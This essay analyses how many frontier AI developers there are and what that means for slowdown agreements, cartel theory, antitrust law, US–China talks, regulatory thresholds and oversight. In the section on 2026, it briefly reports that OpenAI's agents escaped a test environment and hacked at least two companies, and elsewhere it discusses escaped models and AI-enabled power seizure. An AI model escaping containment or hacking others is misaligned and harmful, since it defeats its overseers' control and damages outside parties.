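Developers may also doubt that an agreement will last. If it has a 50% chance each year of collapsing for some other reason, such as a change of government, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.45.

A decisive lead is a bigger problem because the others can no longer punish the cheat. Let q be the chance that a breach gives one developer the whole market permanently. With immediate detection, keeping the promise then pays only if

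δ(1 − q) ≥ 1 − 1/N.

If q is more than 1/N, no amount of patience is enough.

| Developers | Longest hidden breach the agreement survives, δ = 0.9 | The same, δ = 0.45 | Upper limit on q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79 months | 10 months | 50% |
| 3 | 46 months | 6 months | 33% |
| 5 | 25 months | 3 months | 20% |
| 10 | 12 months | 2 months | 10% |

A large training run takes about three months, so if each developer could hide one, five developers could barely sustain an agreement in the less confident case. Three could sustain it with some time to spare.

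Unequal positions also make agreement harder. A firm with share s of the joint profit needs a discount factor δ of at least 1 − s, so if three firms split the profit 50–40–10, the smallest needs 0.9 instead of the 0.67 it would need with an equal split. In AI, this may overstate a small developer's temptation to break the agreement, because it would also need enough chips to serve the customers it won. But a slowdown that froze developers' positions would still offer the least to the one furthest behind.

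The shared danger, by contrast, discourages cheating, since a developer that breaks a safety agreement risks being caught in the resulting disaster. If three very patient developers believe that a rushed model has a one-in-four chance of destroying everything, including the cheat's own winnings, the limit on q rises from 33% to 44%. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary isn't deterred by it, so disagreement about the risk can undermine an agreement even between two firms.

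### Experiments and real cartels

In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler had people choose how much to produce in simulated markets of two to five firms. Pairs sometimes held output down. Groups of three produced about as much as Cournot competition predicts, and groups of four or five produced at least that much. More practice doesn't seem to help larger groups collude. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods, pairs gradually became collusive, but no group of four colluded permanently.

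The number of firms matters less when they can talk or punish a specific firm for cheating. Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann found in 2012 that letting firms talk raised profits in markets of every size they tested, most of all in medium-sized ones. In a 2015 experiment, Christian Roux and Christian Thöni let firms penalise a particular rival, which increased collusion, especially in markets with more firms. Both experiments suggest that four or five AI developers could sustain an explicit agreement to slow down, even if they would never do so through tacit understanding alone. A cloud provider could impose a targeted penalty by refusing to rent chips to a developer that broke the agreement, whereas a return to racing would punish everyone.

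Real cartels also operate with more members than the early experiments would suggest. Arthur Fraas and Douglas Greer examined 606 American price-fixing cases from 1910 to 1972 and found a median of eight firms. Prosecutors may catch large cartels more often than small ones, so the typical cartel could be smaller. The average cartel lasts five to seven years, but the variation is almost as large as the average.

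*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews many studies of why cartels end. Cheating and poor monitoring break up some cartels, but the greatest difficulties are new competitors and adjusting the agreement when conditions change. Monitoring still matters, since successful cartels put a lot of work into it, often through a trade association that collects members' figures.

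Conditions change unusually fast in AI. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, models can keep improving under a fixed limit on training compute. To keep capability constant, the members of an agreement would have to halve the limit every eight months, and they could disagree over each revision.

Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that international cartels were more likely to break up when their members were financially weak, while market interest rates had little effect. By that measure, OpenAI, with its heavy losses, would be a less reliable partner in a slowdown agreement than Google. They also found that cartels lasted longer when members who exceeded their quotas compensated the others, and broke up more often when members retaliated. A slowdown agreement might therefore last longer if a developer that broke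 it had to skip its next training run than if, as in the formula, everyone were released from their promises.

### The calls of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A month later OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies. OpenAI paused some training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI development, according to the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

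On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They called on Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but didn't propose a date or a limit. They also wrote of intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem in the formulas above.

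The heads of the companies went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek a global agreement. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

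Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. This is a useful start because evaluators with badges and company laptops could make a training run much harder to hide. Developers also give up far less by taking this step than they would by slowing down, which Amodei proposed only as a joint step. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who objected that the companies would control the arrangement until they made firm public commitments.

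It is hard to tell whether anyone slowed down. The leaders kept releasing stronger models that autumn, but Altman had said that pacing meant progress that was rapid but slower than possible, and outsiders can't observe how fast the developers could have gone. An agreement would need a limit on something measurable, such as the compute in a training run or the time between finishing a model and using it for research.

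### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a court could put a joint pause in that category. Even a court that weighed the benefits might refuse to count safety as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

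Felstead applies this to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that if a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses and the others pause work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each developer decides alone, greater if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, and greatest if they sign a contract with each other. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that the developers had an agreement.

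Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit on 18 September. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case built almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. OpenAI's policy chief had also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

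The evidence looks weak, because courts usually require more than rivals saying or doing similar things. The companies could probably also afford the damages. If a slowdown cut the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 5%, the loss for every 10 million subscribers would be $120 million a year, or $360 million after tripling. Years of litigation and a court order against further cooperation might deter the companies more than the damages.

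Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Senators had already tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

The idea met a lot of suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies from one country writing the rules under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

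The critics have a point, because slowing down can be profitable. In the earlier example of Sutton's model, three developers each earned $16.7 billion and spent $14.8 billion on quality, leaving $1.9 billion. If all three halved that spending and customers kept paying the same total, each would have $9.3 billion left. A regulator couldn't tell from their accounts whether they had cut spending for safety or for profit.

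Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. They suggested that the Justice Department or the FTC could review a particular plan and say whether the agency would challenge it. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all. The panel is small and the Chamber is a business lobby, but the answers came from across the political spectrum. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

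An agreement to slow down is easier to keep when there are few developers, but harder to defend in court. The Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidance would probably cover shared tests and incident reports more easily than a limit on speed. Under the previous guidelines, from 2000, the agencies normally did not challenge a lawful research collaboration if at least three comparable rivals remained outside it. With only three or four leading developers, a slowdown that included all of them would not meet that condition, and one that left three out would achieve little.

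Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to stop at a given threshold would mostly remove the problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. It would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

### Developers outside the agreement

Chinese and open-weight developers are to a slowdown what new competitors are to a cartel. If the followers are m months behind and can progress faster than the leaders under an agreement, they catch up after

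m/(f − l) months,

where f and l are the followers' and leaders' speeds as fractions of the leaders' normal speed. With a six-month lag, leaders at half speed and followers at full speed, this takes a year. Followers would probably slow down too, because they copy and distil the leaders' models. At three-quarters of normal speed, they would need two years.

An American agreement to slow down could therefore last a year or two without Chinese participation, about as long as Amodei hopes for. The licences now required for renting advanced chips abroad could extend that period. But the followers are unusually close behind on some tests, which suggests that it could also end sooner, and the leaders would need to agree in advance on what to do if it did.

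Open-weight models also make it harder to slow down because nobody can recall the parameters once they are public. Even if a developer stopped training, people elsewhere would continue to modify its last release. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but says it has never advocated a ban on open weights. Less distillation would slow trailing developers without requiring their consent, though it would also protect the leading developers' profits.

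The profits from a slowdown could attract American companies too. In the example above, a fourth developer that matched the reduced quality would earn $9.4 billion and spend $7.4 billion, so entering the market would be profitable. At the level of spending before the slowdown, it would have lost money.

### Talks between the United States and China

Nearly all the developers at or near the frontier are in two countries. If each government could bind its own companies, an agreement among ten developers would become an agreement between two governments, which needs a δ of only 0.5 in the simple formula. The governments would still have to detect breaches, and each might believe a decisive lead was worth far more than any company's profits.

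The United States and China held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) describes the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that November. President Trump said afterward that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. In its account, China called for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

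None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei ranks possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: bans on narrow uses such as making biological weapons, testing models before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general pause. The public results of the talks don't include even a narrow ban, although the incident channel could help each side find out whether an alarming event was an accident or a breach.

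The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies isn't enough, and that verification has to work between countries that distrust each other. Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile launchers from satellites. Satellites can also find large data centres and help estimate their power, but they can't show whether the chips inside are running models for customers or training the next one. Inspectors would need access to the sites or to records of what the chips ran, and neither government has publicly offered the other such access.

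## How the number of developers affects oversight

An agreement to slow down and a law that sets safety standards both need outside inspectors. A regulator watching three developers can know each of them far better than a regulator watching thirty. But the regulator with only three may find it harder to stay independent of them or to shut one down.

### What a small number makes easier

Frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees this as an advantage for oversight, because governments can concentrate on 5–10 very large companies that each start a frontier run only once or twice a year. The AI supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6–59 manufacturers.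 Belfield concedes that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the argument.

Permanent inspectors are more practical when there are few developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at each nuclear power plant. If each AI developer needed 20 evaluators with employee-level access, five developers would need 100 and fifty would need 1,000, which may be more than the number of qualified people who don't already work for a developer. With only five developers, a regulator can also write separate rules for one that publishes its model weights and one that only sells access to its models.

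The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute thinks that with roughly five frontier labs to assess, government assessors could be faster and more independent than the framework's private assessors, who would have to start from scratch.

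### What a small number makes harder

Inspectors who spend years inside one company may come to share its managers' views. In 2009 David Beim of Columbia University reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found examiners too deferential to the banks they supervised. Moving inspectors between companies helps less when there are only three companies, all of which might later offer them a job.

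Having fewer developers also makes it harder for a regulator to tell whether one developer's incident rate is high, because there are fewer others to compare it with. When large water companies in England and Wales want to merge, competition authorities consider whether the merger would leave the water regulator with too few companies to compare. AI developers can also check each other directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they tested each other's models and published the results.

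It is also hard to punish a company that many others depend on. The auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed after its indictment in 2002, which left four large accounting firms. Three years later the US Justice Department settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, reportedly in part because officials feared that only three would remain. An order suspending all of Anthropic's models for 45 days would have cost the company about $8 billion in sales at its third-quarter rate, and customers who had built their software on Claude would have pressed the government to lift the order. Companies that already use models from several developers would suffer less, so enforcement depends on customers' habits as well as on the number of developers.

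### Whom the laws cover

Lawmakers have mostly defined frontier developers by the compute behind their models, by their revenue, or by both.

| Rule | Training compute | Company size | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
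| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | No test | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on market access |

In California, every developer above the compute threshold has some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but only those also above the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework. New York rewrote its law in March to track California's closely, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The change cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes. But New York has also given a new state office the power to make rules, so it can adapt the details without a new vote (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier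 AI Models*, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A revenue test exempts start-ups but can miss a dangerous one. Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling anything. The original New York State Senate bill would have covered such a company once it had spent $100 million on computing for frontier models. Under the amended law, a developer that kept a powerful model for its own research could avoid the heavier duties until it had customers. Anthropic's proposal from June would close this gap by also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026).

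Europe's compute threshold is easy to exceed. At the cost per operation of DeepSeek V3's final training run, a run at that threshold would cost about $17 million, and one at the American states' threshold would cost about $170 million.

### Why a fixed threshold catches more models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models will be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It estimated the compute used in the largest training run by multiplying expected spending on the run by chip performance per dollar and the run's length, then assumed that other models would use roughly the same fractions of that compute as in the past. It counted versions fine-tuned from the same base model as one model.

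| Scenario | By 2027 | By 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two developers keep investing, and spending levels off | 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Recent trends continue | 30 | 235 | 11 |
| AI is very profitable and widely developed | 80 | 528 | 56 |

Even in the top row, the count rises sixfold in three years because the leaders release new models every year and followers reach the old threshold as chips get cheaper. An evaluator that had to test every new model would test about 17 a year in this scenario and 68 a year if recent trends continue.

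Based on recent trends, Epoch AI expects the compute used in the largest training run to grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would grow tenfold relative to a fixed regulatory threshold every 18 months. Belfield assumes that governments will raise the threshold to keep the number of regulated models small. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run, which is Epoch AI's cutoff for models "near" it, would cover only 11 new models in 2030.

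But a higher threshold can let dangerous models through. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a threshold meant to catch that capability would have to fall to an eighth of its level in two years, while one meant to track the largest training run would have to rise 21-fold. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because larger models exist. Governments could use compute to decide which developers to inspect closely, and also test smaller models for a few specific dangers.

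### Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
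- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run.
- Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next.
- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

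Amodei suggested a wait of 60–90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei argued that only a law can bind everybody, because a single company that defects can endanger the public.

A leaked draft bill from September is milder. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that the draft never names Anthropic and that the link to the company comes from a Politico report. The bill covers models above 10²⁵ operations, includes a $500 million revenue test, and requires an outside evaluation every 180 days, though many models would already have a successor by then. A court could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. States could no longer set their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation.

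The November essay instead argues that most federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and it argues against any weakening of developers' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices woefully inadequate.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). In October he had warned that the draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

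The economist George Stigler, who contributed most to the theory of regulatory capture, argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, especially to keep competitors out. Between 1950 and 1974, the board that regulated American airlines received 79 applications to start a major carrier and approved none of them. Small groups are better at getting the rules they want because each member receives a larger share of the gain. Suppose a rule is worth $300 million to an industry, takes $50 million of lobbying to obtain, and costs each of 300 million customers a dollar, which is too little for any of them to fight over. If three firms share the gain equally, each gets $100 million and would pay for the lobbying alone, but if thirty firms share it, each gets only $10 million and would not.

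The evidence on whether compliance costs deter entrants is mixed. Stephen Ryan found in 2012 that amendments to the US Clean Air Act had raised the sunk cost of entering the cement industry, which hurt customers and protected existing producers. After Europe's data-protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and launches of new ones fell by half, according to a study by Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues. But in 2018 Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok compared American industries and found that federal regulation explained little or none of the long decline in new firms.

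For AI, the effect of compliance costs depends mostly on the size of the company. A cost of $20 million a year would be less than 0.1% of OpenAI's fixed cost, so it would hardly change the number of developers at the frontier, but it would be 40% of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a low compute threshold on its own, but weak if the threshold is combined with a well-designed size test. Businesses that customise large open-weight models remain a grey area, because the leaked draft counts fine-tuning together with the original training run. Safety advocates reply that small models, especially those anybody can download and modify, can be dangerous too.

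The waiting period seems unlikely to be an attempt to burden start-ups, since it most burdens the developers whose models are best at AI research. It could still help the leading developer keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the company winning the race should shape the rules for it.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's leaked draft bill served the company's business interests. It says the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after similar complaints from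 safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

### One public project

Some people would deliberately reduce the number of developers. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Members would get access to the chips they need. Belfield argues that the partnership could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or by one state. In 2024, no developer had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Guarding one project should be easier than guarding several, and the partnership's members would no longer race each other.

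A merger could also speed up AI development. Under Epoch AI's "train once, deploy many" formula, four equal developers that pooled their chips would quadruple their combined output. China might respond by accelerating its own work. Secrecy might also fail, as it did when Soviet spies obtained bomb designs from the Manhattan Project.

Concentration of power is the most serious objection. Korinek and Vipra point out that if AI could do all cognitive work, the market for models would be the whole economy, and whoever controlled it would have unprecedented political power. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, because it could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped past coups. In response, Belfield proposes sharing control among allies, so that no single government or company runs the project.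 This would help only if the other allies could stop the one that hosted the data centres.

Adding developers makes it less likely that all of them have a serious flaw at once, but more likely that at least one does. Suppose each developer's model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. With one developer, the chance that every user depends on a flawed model is 10%. With three independent developers, the chance that all three models are flawed is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 27%. More developers are therefore safer if the danger is losing a service that everyone needs, but fewer are safer if one escaped model could cause a catastrophe. Real developers copy each other's methods and train on each other's outputs, so their flaws aren't independent, and adding developers protects against a shared flaw less than it would in this example.

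A single project would lack outside checks. The founders of Anthropic could leave OpenAI when they disagreed with it, but a researcher who objected to the only project would have no rival to join. Secrecy rules might stop outsiders from testing the models. An independent inspectorate could replace some of these checks if the project's owners let it report unfavorable findings.

### Regulating developers as utilities

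Narechania and Sitaraman favour utility-style oversight, which could include control of prices and products, public alternatives, and requirements for democratic governance. Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing for now, and think price controls would be especially harmful to innovation.

Price regulation could also work against safety. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a utility allowed a fixed return on its capital has a reason to buy too much capital. An AI developer under the same rule would have a reason to build more data centres, although a regulator could cap prices instead. Utilities also normally have to serve everyone who pays, while a careful developer may need to restrict its strongest model to a few customers. Inspecting a developer's accounts and equipment, as regulators do with utilities, would be more useful for safety than controlling its prices,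 and it doesn't require a finding that AI is a natural monopoly.

### Keeping entry open

Korinek and Vipra see policies against excessive concentration as a way to check power as well as help customers. Governments can review hiring deals that remove start-ups as competitors, forbid cloud companies from discriminating against rival developers, and pay for public computing. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, but cleared the deal.

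Public computing can more easily support developers behind the frontier than those at it. The European Union plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, while OpenAI was already using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A gigafactory could be used to train a good model a few months behind the frontier. Universities and government testers could also use it to check developers' claims independently, which would strengthen oversight without adding another competitor.
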